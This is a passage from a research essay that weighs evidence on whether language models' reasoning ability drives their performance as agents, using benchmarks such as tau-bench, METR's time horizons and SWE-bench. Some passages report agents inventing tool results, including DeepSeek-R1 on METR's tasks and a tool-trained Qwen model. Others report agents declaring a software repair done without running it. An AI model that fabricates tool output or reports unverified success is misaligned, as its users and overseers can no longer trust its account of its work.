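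*APTBench* attempted an even harder prediction, because its general scores came from base models and its agentic scores from finished ones. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, show how much the training between those two stages can matter. Working at Meta, they saved copies of a small model at regular points in pretraining, gave each copy the same later training, and measured how well it called tools. A formula fitted to the early copies predicted the later copies' results well from 20 ordinary tests, with programming tests weighted most heavily. When they instead varied the later training, the model scored 0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on long reasoning problems alone and 25% after training on agentic data alone. No test of the base model could have predicted that difference, because both versions started from the same base model.

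Chance could account for much of the remaining disagreement. With 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. With 14 models, 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the ranges overlap. The benchmarks also differ, since Song and colleagues mostly predicted coding performance and Guo and colleagues predicted customer service performance.

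### What prediction can show about dependence

A test can predict agentic performance even if agents don't use the abilities it measures. Picture puzzles help predict how well a model repairs text files, but developers wouldn't train a model on them to improve its programming. Reasoning tests could likewise predict agentic scores through a general factor that reflects the developer's money and skill. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the weights in their formula as associations, not causes.

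A failed prediction can be more informative than a successful one, provided that the tests are reliable and still distinguish between the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored better than most of the 15 models on reasoning and close to the top on knowledge, but it acted poorly in the bank. So reasoning well isn't sufficient for acting well, though it could be necessary.

These studies are a poor test of whether an agent must reason well to perform well. All 15 of Guo and colleagues' models scored between 63 and 74 on reasoning, so none reasons badly by any ordinary standard. A formula fitted to these models can't show how well an agent with far worse reasoning would perform.

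## Experiments that change how much an agent thinks

Researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without explicit thinking. Any difference in success then can't come from the developer's budget, the model's size or its release date, as it could if they compared different models. In these experiments, thinking has helped agents a lot when they had to follow complicated rules or build on their own earlier conclusions. It has barely helped some models repair software, and it has made agents worse at a few kinds of action. But these experiments only change how much a model writes for itself, not how well it can reason.

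### Thoughts between actions

The best-known early experiment of this kind is ReAct (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a way of prompting a model to write thoughts between its actions. The researchers gave PaLM, a large Google model that predates reasoning models, a few worked examples of each task. They tested one version in which the examples included thoughts as well as actions, and another in which they deleted the thoughts.

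In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, PaLM completed 71% of tasks when it wrote out its thoughts and 45% when it didn't, with the best set of prompt examples for each method. In a simulated online shop, it bought the right item 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without. But on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored about 27% with thoughts and 26% without, and it scored 29% when it thought without looking anything up.

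Without thoughts, the agent in the household game often failed to break a chore into parts or lost track of where things were. The thoughts that prevented this were simple, such as a note that it had found the plate and now had to wash it. ReAct is therefore good evidence that agents benefit from a running commentary on their work, but it provides little evidence about whether they benefit from doctorate-level reasoning.

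### Following rules and remembering conclusions

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only saves the model's written thoughts in the history so that it can see them later. Claude could already think at length before it started to answer. According to The Decoder, the tool lets it also think partway through, after other tools have returned new information.

Anthropic tested the tool on tau-bench, the customer service benchmark. On the airline tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 37% to 57%. On the retail tasks, where the rules are easier to follow, it rose only from 78.3% to 81.2%.

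The airline result combines the effects of two changes, the tool and a prompt with examples of how to check a request against the airline's rules. The results table in the same post has slightly different figures but lists the effects separately. Success rose from a baseline of 33% to 40% with the tool alone, about the same as with ordinary thinking before the answer, and to 58% with the tool and the prompt. So roughly 70% of the improvement appeared only when Anthropic also told Claude what to think about.

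The M2 model from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, thinks before every action. The company compared the model's scores when the harness kept those thoughts in the history with its scores when the harness discarded them after each round.

| Benchmark | Thoughts kept | Thoughts discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
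| GAIA (research questions) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (web research) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Neither condition limited how much M2 could think, so this is mainly a test of memory. The differences make sense if they depend on whether the agent can recover a lost conclusion from somewhere else. A coding agent that forgets why it edited a file can still read the file and run the tests, but a customer service agent that has worked out which refund rule applies may have recorded this only in its thoughts.

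The differences may also be larger for M2 than for another model. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes keeping the thoughts across tool calls as part of M2's design, so a history without them may be unlike those it was trained on.

### Carrying out a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers. On every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total.

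Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single turn. The models also became less accurate over successive turns, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, models that weren't thinking, including the larger ones, made more new mistakes. Models that thought before each answer did not.

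The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn when it could think. GPT-5 did more than 1,000, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432. These are large differences for a task that only requires looking up numbers and adding them. Because small errors compound over a long task, an agent can gain a lot from thinking that involves no difficult inference.

### Looking things up

An agent can't get facts it lacks just by thinking. *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) compared how much thinking, tools and size helped Qwen3 models answer the 165 questions of GAIA. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In the setup with tools, a single model took turns as planner, web searcher, programmer and note-keeper. Either no role used explicit thinking, only the planner did, or all of them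 did. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No tools, no thinking | No tools, thinking | Tools, no thinking | Tools, planner thinks | Tools, all roles think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| 4B-Instruct | 9.7 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| 8B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 16.4 |
| 14B | 7.3 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
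| 32B | 9.7 | 12.7 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 23.0 |

When the models did not think, giving them tools raised their scores by nearly 9 points on average. Once they had tools, letting every role think added only 0.4 points on average and lowered the scores of three of the five models. The best 4-billion-parameter agent answered 30 questions, while the 32-billion-parameter model without tools answered 21.

Most effects of thinking are too small to trust individually. For example, the 32B model's drop from 25.5% to 23.0% is a difference of four questions. The benefit of tools is more reliable because all five models show it.

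A good model still matters. When the models ran without thinking, going from 4B to 32B added 3.6 points without tools and 12.1 points with them. The larger gain with tools fits the conjunctive model of success, in which an agent needs both abilities at once, but it also fits the compensatory formula, which predicts a bigger gain in the middle of its curve than near zero. Fitted to the other three scores, the formula predicts about 20% for the 32B model with tools. The model answered about eight more questions than predicted, which could be luck.

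Two questions show how thinking can hurt an agent's performance. One asked who was prime minister in April 1977 of the first place named in the Book of Esther. Without thinking, the 32B model searched for the place, found that it was India, and then searched for India's prime minister. With thinking, it skipped the second search and named the prime minister of a different country. The other question was about a photograph in a museum. The model found the answer in three searches without thinking, but with thinking it turned to the unrelated history of a private military company and used all 15 of its permitted tool calls.

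Thinking helped in other cases. One task was to calculate how many thousand hours a marathon runner would need to run to the Moon. The 32B model correctly answered 17 with thinking, but answered 17,000 without it. Żywot and colleagues conclude that thinking helps an agent break down a problem and follow its constraints, but can also make the agent skip tools it needs or fail to stop.

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) kept the reasoning easy but made the facts hard to find. It took more than 7,000 school word problems from GSM8K and split the facts of each across about four documents in a database of about 32,000. The agent sees only the question and has to search for the facts. To work out what someone spent on baking, for instance, it might have to find one receipt for flour and another for chocolate.

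| Model | Correct answers | Searches per problem | Problems where it found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok-4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower than when the question included all the facts, and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 80 points lower. None of the tested models solved the hardest 12% of the problems, some of which may be impossible because of how the researchers built the database. Even allowing for those, there is a wide gap that the arithmetic can't explain.

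Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, yet it usually stopped after about three searches. DeepSeek-V3 often didn't search at all. Stopping too early is only part of the problem, because accuracy barely improved when Zhu and colleagues told three weaker models to continue whenever they tried to stop. The better agents tended to return to a topic after moving on from it, as a person might search the receipts again after learning a name from another document.

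The researchers then tried to encourage this with a "revisit" tool. It works exactly like the search tool, but they instructed the model to use it for returning to earlier searches. They compared it with other added tools and with a prompt to think more. Adding tools and prompting for more thinking both usually helped. The added tools did better than the prompt on two of the four models and about as well on the others.

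The amount of thinking predicted success poorly across models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 730 tokens per problem and Grok-4 about 3,800, with similar results. GSM-Agent is good evidence that a model can reason well enough to solve a problem and still fail because it doesn't get the facts. But working out which fact is missing also takes a little reasoning, so GSM-Agent isn't quite a test of acting without reasoning.

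### Moving around a room

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that see through a simulated robot's camera. The agent moves by choosing an action and an amount, such as turning left by 30 degrees. The researchers separated four skills: describing what is in view, planning a chore with ready-made movement commands, moving to within a meter of a visible object, and turning the camera to center an object in view.

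Peng and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with and without thinking before each action. With thinking, both models got better overall at describing and planning, but worse at moving to an object and aiming the camera. The researchers suggest that long thoughts interfere with simple movements, and compare this to the division of labor between the parts of the human brain that reason and those that control movement.

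The paper's scores for 15 models make it unlikely that thinking is always bad for movement. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored highest both at aiming the camera (64% success) and at moving to an object (63%). GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, aimed the camera correctly only 7.5% of the time. These models differ in many ways besides thinking, so the comparison can't prove that thinking helps. The effect of thinking may depend on whether a model's training included thinking about positions and angles.

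In another experiment, the researchers helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one skill at a time. When it had to move objects or answer questions about a room, it did better if they broke the task into steps or let it jump straight to any object it could see. When it had to find an object and aim the camera at it, a ready-made plan made little difference, but a command that aimed the camera automatically helped much more. As the conjunctive model would predict, better planning was of little use to an agent that couldn't carry out the last step.

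### Repairing software

In mid-2025 some AI forecasters observed that thinking seemed to help OpenAI's models with agentic software engineering but not Anthropic's. Part of their evidence was that Anthropic's main published SWE-bench scores came from runs without thinking, and a company has an incentive to publish its best scores.

Later figures support the claim about Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results on three sets of software tasks, with and without thinking, averaged over five runs.

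| Benchmark | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder problems) | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (nine programming languages) | 76.2% | 76.2% |

On Terminal-Bench, where agents work from a command line, doubling the limit on thinking raised the score only from 57.8% to 59.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The "think" tool had also improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's software repairs only slightly, by 1.6% according to The Decoder.

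OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified with thinking, and the chart that accompanied the launch shows 52.8% without it. But OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system that contains a fast model and a separate reasoning model. If the lower score came from the fast model, some of the 22-point difference is due to the change of model rather than to thinking.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified at high and low reasoning effort. It solved 29% of the problems at high effort and 21% at low.

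So the forecasters were right about the pattern, at least for these models. This doesn't show that Claude needs less reasoning to repair software, because with thinking switched off it can still write a short plan in its ordinary messages before it calls a tool, much as PaLM did in ReAct. Anthropic may also have trained it more on software tasks with thinking off, so that it learned to work things out by reading code and running tests.

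Cuadron and colleagues mainly studied agents that think when they should act. They examined about 4,000 trajectories and described three forms of overthinking. Some agents keep planning and never act. Some issue several actions at once without waiting for the result of the first. Others predict that their repair will work and end the task without running it. A language model scored each trajectory for overthinking, and agents with higher scores solved fewer problems.

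That correlation could arise because hard problems cause both overthinking and failure. The researchers' practical test is more persuasive. They ran o1 twice on each problem at the low setting and kept the attempt with less overthinking. This solved 27% of the problems, nearly as many as one attempt at the high setting, for a little over half the cost.

"Overthinking" is a slightly misleading name, because o1 scored worse for it at the low reasoning setting than at the high one. The fault is that the agent predicts a result instead of observing it, which it can do in a single sentence by writing that the tests should now pass.

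### Putting exam questions in a harness

GSM-Agent removes the facts from reasoning problems. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead left the problems complete and added tools that the models didn't strictly need. It tested three open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6) in three popular harnesses (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode), and compared the results with each model's direct answers, given in one response without tools.

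Qwen did worse on all five question-and-answer benchmarks in every harness. Gemma did better on all five in ZeroClaw. Kimi did better on one benchmark and worse on another in OpenClaw.

Totals like these hide larger changes on individual questions. Answering directly, Qwen got 159 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond right. With each harness, it got 8 to 13 of the questions it had missed right, but failed 18 to 36 of those it had answered correctly. Qwen answered 175 questions correctly at least once, with or without a harness. Some of the increase from 159 is probably luck, since a model tends to solve more questions in four attempts of any kind than in one.

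In a separate test, the researchers removed the tool descriptions from OpenCode and left the rest of the harness running. Kimi made four attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems in each condition. Removing the descriptions raised its correct attempts from 104 to 116 out of 120, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell by one. Removing the tools usually helped in OpenCode but hurt in ZeroClaw. Adding written guides to solving problems improved accuracy in only 2 of 16 comparisons.

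A model can therefore reason less well simply because it is working inside an agent's loop, with tools to consider and instructions to follow. This matters for Altman's claim that reasoners quickly enable agents, since a model's score on an exam without tools may overstate how well it reasons as an agent. A developer might have to train the model in its harness for it to reason as well there as it does on the exam.

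The choice of harness seems to matter less for the leading models on METR's tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that earlier tests had found these two specialized coding harnesses probably no better than the simpler ones METR normally uses. These tests compared one harness with another, though, and METR's tasks can't be done without one.

### What a model can do without writing its thoughts

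Switching off a model's explicit thinking leaves its network unchanged, so the model can still do any reasoning that happens within its layers. That includes any reasoning it learned through training in explicit thinking and can now do without writing out the steps.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing any thoughts. It estimates how long a person would take to solve problems that the model solves half the time under this condition. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is about three minutes. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini writes about 1,500 tokens of thought on problems at that level.

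Three minutes isn't much time for a hard mathematics problem, which may be why thinking has such a large effect on exams. Three minutes is more useful in an agent's work, which consists of smaller steps. In the invoicing repair, a programmer needs less than three minutes to choose a search term or notice that the tax calculation received a blank. An agent that can still write to files can also do longer reasoning in them.

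Claude Opus 4.5's equal scores therefore show only that it didn't need long written thoughts to repair software, not that it could have managed with worse reasoning. Similarly, M2's poor customer service without its record of earlier thoughts doesn't prove that customer service requires strong reasoning, because M2 lost information it had already worked out. Separating the effect of reasoning ability from the effect of written thoughts would require models that differ in how well they reason, not just in how much they write.

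Switching thinking off is also likely to reveal less each year. Redwood Research finds that the amount of reasoning models can do without writing, measured by how long it would take a person, doubles about once a year. It projects roughly 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An agent that could do 25 minutes of a person's reasoning between actions would seldom need to write anything down except to remember it.

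## Experiments that train one ability and measure the other

Training can change how well a model reasons, unlike switching off explicit thinking, so researchers can train a model to reason and test whether it acts better, or train it to act and test whether it reasons better. Reasoning training alone has been an unreliable way to make an agent. It was associated with a large gain for DeepSeek's model in text games but only a small one on METR's tasks, and several smaller reasoning models did not use the tools they were given. A fairly small amount of practice with tools fixed much of this.

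### DeepSeek's two models

DeepSeek-V3 is an unusually good comparison for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, a chatbot it had released less than a month earlier, so the two have the same size and pretraining. The main difference is R1's long training in reasoning, which improved its performance much more on programming puzzles than on software repairs. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* cites gains over V3 of 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, which both consist of programming puzzles. R1 gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs.

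In March 2025 METR reported how R1 did as an agent on 76 tasks that take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours. At every step, the harness asked the model for a plan, three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it. The model then rated each command twice, and the harness ran the one with the highest average rating. R1's time horizon was slightly above 35 minutes and V3's was slightly below 33. R1 was also only marginally better than V3 on six machine learning research problems, and METR called the small difference striking.

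R1's trajectories suggest why it didn't do better. Sometimes it called a tool in its chain of thought and made up the result, though the tool had never run. When told to give exactly one command, it occasionally gave none or several. It was also bad at recovering from mistakes. It repeatedly tried and failed to debug its own code, and METR thought it might have done better by starting over.

V3's problems were partly different from R1's. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* reports that V3 repeated failing actions many times and tended to behave like a chatbot. It also made simple arithmetic mistakes, such as comparing two decimals incorrectly, which led it to misread its own scores. METR didn't list arithmetic among R1's common failures, so reasoning training may have removed that obstacle and left the others in place. Under the conjunctive model, this is how a large gain in reasoning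 could produce a small gain in agency.

The comparison has weaknesses, and METR points out several of them. METR spent less than a week adapting its harness to R1, and it suspected that even basic training for agency could improve both models significantly. The harness also discarded R1's thoughts after each step. METR found that its changes to the harness, including this one, helped R1 in trial runs, but MiniMax's M2 did much worse on some tasks when it lost its earlier thoughts. V3 also did a fair amount of explicit thinking, since it had to write a plan and rate six commands before every action.

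METR measured both models again in June 2025, along with their updated versions, and found a wider gap. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and added a set of shorter tasks. The table gives the time horizons in minutes and includes METR's figures for a pair of OpenAI models.

| Chatbot | Reasoning model | Chatbot's horizon | Reasoning model's horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 18.5 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
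| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 23.1 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | o1-preview | 9.2 | 22.1 | 2.4 |

The plausible ranges for R1 (14 to 51 minutes) and V3 (9 to 35 minutes) overlap a lot, but some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same for both models, so the difference could still be real. The order reversed at higher reliability. The tasks that R1-0528 completed 80% of the time were 3.8 minutes long, compared with 5.3 minutes for V3-0324.

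METR had already said in March that the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview was much larger. But comparing those two models is a worse experiment, because they may not share a base model, OpenAI may have given o1-preview other training as well, and METR ran them in different harnesses.

### The same models in text games

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Slow*, found a far bigger advantage for R1. They tested models on two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments), and also trained small Qwen models on them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

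| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 52.0 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.0 | 40.0 | 56.5 |
| o3 | 74.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 2.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from R1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard reinforcement learning on the games | 83.5 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues' own method | 92.5 | 72.0 | 82.3 |

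These are the updated versions of R1 and V3, but that doesn't explain the contrast with METR's results. The same two versions averaged 54% and 50% on METR's tasks in June, a gap of 4 points instead of 27.5.

The harness is a likelier reason. V3 wrote only about 1,100 tokens in a whole game, roughly a tenth of what R1 wrote, whereas METR's harness made it plan at every step. So the games compared an agent that thought a lot with one that hardly thought. The tasks also differ. A game command such as "open door to bathroom" is hard to get wrong, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding where to look and what to do next. METR's tasks involve writing and debugging programs, where R1's poor recovery from mistakes would hurt it more. Neither study tested the models on the other's tasks, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

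The lower half of the table is evidence against the idea that agency requires good reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B is a weak reasoner. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured it at 31% on GPQA Diamond, not far above guessing. Yet after training on the games, it beat both R1 and o3.

The training method that did best teaches the model to choose among four depths of thinking at every step, from no explicit reasoning to comparing the likely results of several actions. The trained model used no explicit reasoning on 55% of its steps in ALFWorld and 73% in ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, it planned most deeply at the start and acted more automatically later. With standard reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, the model used the greatest depth on about three-quarters of its steps and completed fewer tasks.

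However, the small model had thousands of practice games and the large ones had none. The result therefore shows that an agent can do a narrow, practiced task without good reasoning, but not that it could do several days of varied work that way.

### Reasoning models that ignore their tools

A model that reasons well may still not learn to use a helpful tool. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and let it run code in a program interpreter while it worked. The model solved many of the problems from the start but hardly used the interpreter, and its tool calls fell to almost zero during training. If reasoning were nearly sufficient for agency, a good reasoning model would start using a tool when it was useful.

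This happened even though the reward included a bonus for each tool call, up to a limit. Group relative policy optimization only compares attempts with one another, so a bonus has little effect when almost none of them use the tool.

To get around this, the researchers first trained the model to imitate about 3,000 trajectories in which another model used the interpreter well. The model then began using the interpreter and improved. It started ahead of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size without the long reasoning training, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught up. Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have to unlearn the habit of working everything out themselves, so it is better to start from an ordinary instruction-following model. Both models may instead have been approaching the limit of what a model this small can do on the test. In either case, reasoning training seems to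 have helped mildly, by putting the model ahead at the start of agent training, but didn't improve its final performance.

The ordinary model couldn't use the interpreter effectively either. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, it solved 47% of the problems without the interpreter and only 16% with it. After the full training, it solved 70% with the interpreter.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 30% of the AIME 2025 problems after imitating real trajectories, but only 4% after imitating examples made by an earlier method, which replaced some of the steps in a written solution with tool calls. Both kinds of example show how to call the tool, but the real trajectories also show the model deciding that a call would help, checking the result and changing its approach after an error. Learning the format for a tool call is evidently a small part of learning to use tools well.

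*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same avoidance in a larger model. The researchers gave Qwen3 models an interpreter and hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

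The two reasoning models did worse when they had a tool, even though they almost never used it. The ordinary model's performance fell more than either of theirs, so the problem isn't limited to reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues take the reasoning models' decline as a sign that long reasoning is easily disrupted, but adding tools and instructions to the prompt seems to distract all three models, much as popular harnesses made Qwen3.5-27B worse at exam questions.

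A reasoning model can call a tool and still use it poorly. On one problem, Qwen3-30B-Thinking worked out by hand how many arrangements satisfied some conditions and got 75.625, which can't be right because the answer must be a whole number. It then ran one short program to check, but the program contained the same wrong assumptions and silently rounded the result down, so the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88. A version that Cheng and colleagues had trained to alternate between thinking and running code used the same mathematical method, but it computed the intermediate results as it went and got the right answer.

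These experiments involve mathematics with a calculator-like tool, which is very different from customer service or days of office work. But they do show that reasoning well and using a tool at the right moment are separate skills in these models. They also give some support to Altman's "relatively quickly", because 3,000 examples were enough to get a reasoning model to start using its tool.

### Adding practice in acting

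The Russian company Yandex came to a similar conclusion with a larger model and real agentic tests. Its *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Near the end of pretraining, Yandex added a stage of training on difficult math and programming problems with long worked solutions.

At first this stage contained no examples of tool use. Yandex gave the resulting model and a Qwen base model the same agent training, and its own model did substantially worse on most agentic benchmarks. When Yandex added tool-use trajectories to pretraining, the gap narrowed substantially, and its model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. Later reinforcement learning also went more smoothly and reached a higher level in the version trained on these trajectories.

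Yandex gives no figures for this comparison, and another company trained the rival model on its own data. A fairer test would have compared Yandex's model before and after reasoning training, with no tool data in either version. Without that test, we can conclude that reasoning training wasn't enough, but not that it was useless. Meta's small MobileLLM-R2 is a more extreme case, as it solved no tasks in SWE-bench Verified after reasoning training alone.

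Yandex does compare its model before and after the final version of the reasoning stage, which included tool use. Both models then got the same agent training. Success rose from 31% to 54% on SWE-bench Verified and from 69% to 74% on a newer version of tau-bench. Yandex presents this as a benefit of the reasoning stage, but the stage trained both reasoning and tool use, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

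Before the agent training, the new stage had raised the share of AIME 2026 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 33% to 97%. After both versions had the same further training, the version with the new stage led in single attempts by only 4 points on another mathematics competition and 7 on programming contests. That modest difference in reasoning seems unlikely to account for the whole 23-point difference in software repair. But when Yandex tested adding software engineering data by itself, the gain on a software repair test was only 3 points. The two kinds of training may have helped each other.

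Yandex also found that adding new kinds of tasks improved its agents more than adding more tasks of the same kind. This fits Patel's suspicion that agents must practice each skill separately, in which case variety helped only by covering more of the test. It would also fit if agents also learn something general about acting, since varied practice is a good way to teach it.

### Learning to act with and without thinking

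In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on one environment at a time and tested it on the others to see how the training affected its performance there. The environments were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, the online shop WebShop, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. In some runs the model generated reasoning before every action, in both training and testing, and in others it generated only the action.

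Thinking wasn't essential in the environment where the model practiced. From one starting point, it reached 77% in ALFWorld without thinking and 73% with it. From another starting point, practice without thinking raised success in Sokoban by 61 points, compared with 36 points with thinking.

In an unfamiliar environment, however, thinking made a large difference. After practice in ALFWorld, the model bought the right item in WebShop 30.5% of the time with thinking and 1.0% without it. The next table covers the other three training environments, all from the second starting point. The last two columns average the success rates in the three environments other than the one used for practice.

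| Practiced in | Gain there, thinking | Gain there, no thinking | Success elsewhere, thinking | Success elsewhere, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.7 | 14.5 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 60.7 | 22.3% | 14.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 20.2 | 17.5 | 22.5% | 17.6% |

The paper describes some of these losses as drops of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate, but the underlying figures are better with thinking in all but one case. After practice in WebShop from the first starting point, the model did slightly better elsewhere without thinking.

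We would expect this pattern if reasoning is an enabler, as Yao argues, but two details weaken the support for his view. Even with thinking, the model that had practiced in one environment did worse in the others than it had before practicing, so thinking limited the loss of old skills rather than carrying new ones over. The researchers also changed training and testing together, so some of the difference may come from the test. A model that has to act at once might do badly in WebShop whatever its training.

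The researchers also ran into the capability floor. Their model almost never completed a ScienceWorld task, and long reinforcement learning didn't help. They first had to train it to imitate expert demonstrations, which raised its success rate to 18%. Reinforcement learning then added another 20 points. Yu and colleagues had similar trouble with Qwen2.5-7B, which made no progress on their 30,000 training problems until they chose a set that matched its ability. In both cases the model was too weak to learn from its own attempts, but the researchers got around this without first improving its general reasoning.

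### Does practice in acting improve reasoning?

If reasoning grows out of acting, as Sutton believes, then training a model to act should also improve its reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct tests of this. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the model sees two actions in random order, the expert's and an alternative proposed by an untrained copy of the model. It thinks about which is better and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's, but the thinking itself is not graded.

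The researchers added this as a first stage before ordinary agent training, and it improved the results. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 32.9 out of 100 after learning to judge actions and then imitating the expert, compared with 21.9 after imitation alone. Adding reinforcement learning at the end raised these scores to 34.6 and 30.5. When the model judged actions without first reasoning about them, the final score was 28.1, so the first stage seems to have helped in this environment because of the reasoning.

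They then gave general reasoning tests to versions of the model that had trained only on household chores in ALFWorld.

| Training on ALFWorld | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 51.5% |
| Judging actions | 87.7% | 53.4% |
| Imitating the expert | 87.0% | 44.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 52.4% |

Liu, Liu and colleagues present the second row as evidence that learning to judge actions improves reasoning in general. But the gain on each test is only about four questions, roughly the typical variation between repeated runs of the original model, and that is too small to support Sutton's view. This stage also isn't a pure test of his view, because the model doesn't act. It answers a question that contains everything it needs to judge which action is better, so the task is much closer to an exam than to learning by exploring an environment.

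Seen that way, the experiment is better evidence for transfer from reasoning to acting. After the judging stage alone, with no practice in producing actions, the model's ScienceWorld score rose from 18.7 to 30.0 and its ALFWorld success rate from 50% to 62%. This suggests that reasoning practice can make a model a better agent, at least when the practice is about what an agent should do next, which is a much more direct preparation than competition mathematics.

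The loss in the third row is larger than any of the gains. Imitating short trajectories lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond by nearly 7 points. In one case, the model switched between contradictory estimates and guessed wrong, after writing more than three times as much as the model that had learned to judge actions. Reinforcement learning after imitation restored the score. Maggie Huan and colleagues found a related difference in 2025, when they studied whether training in mathematics transfers to other abilities. According to Liu, Guan and colleagues' summary of that study, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's performance on other kinds of tasks than imitation did.

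Cheng and colleagues found that training a model to use tools can make it reason worse without them. After their 4-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate only trajectories with tool use, its accuracy without tools fell from 54% to 34%. Because it had been trained to run code, it wrote programs in its reasoning and made up their output, often until it ran out of space. Mixing ordinary solutions into the training data brought its accuracy without tools back up to 49%. R1 also invented tool results on METR's tasks, but it had not had this kind of training, so the error can have more than one cause.

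They then used reinforcement learning on very hard mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. In the end, both of their models reasoned better without tools than before. Average scores on five mathematics tests rose from 58% to 62% for the small model and from 67% to 73% for the large one. With tools, the models reached 72% and 82%. The training problems were all mathematical, so the gains without tools may come from more practice at mathematics rather than from learning to use a tool. But they show that a model can learn to act without becoming a worse reasoner, provided its training covers both.

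### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, because training a large model many times costs too much. Small models can still provide counterexamples. One weak reasoner that becomes a good agent shows that strong reasoning isn't always required, and one reasoning model that doesn't use its tools shows that reasoning doesn't always lead to tool use.

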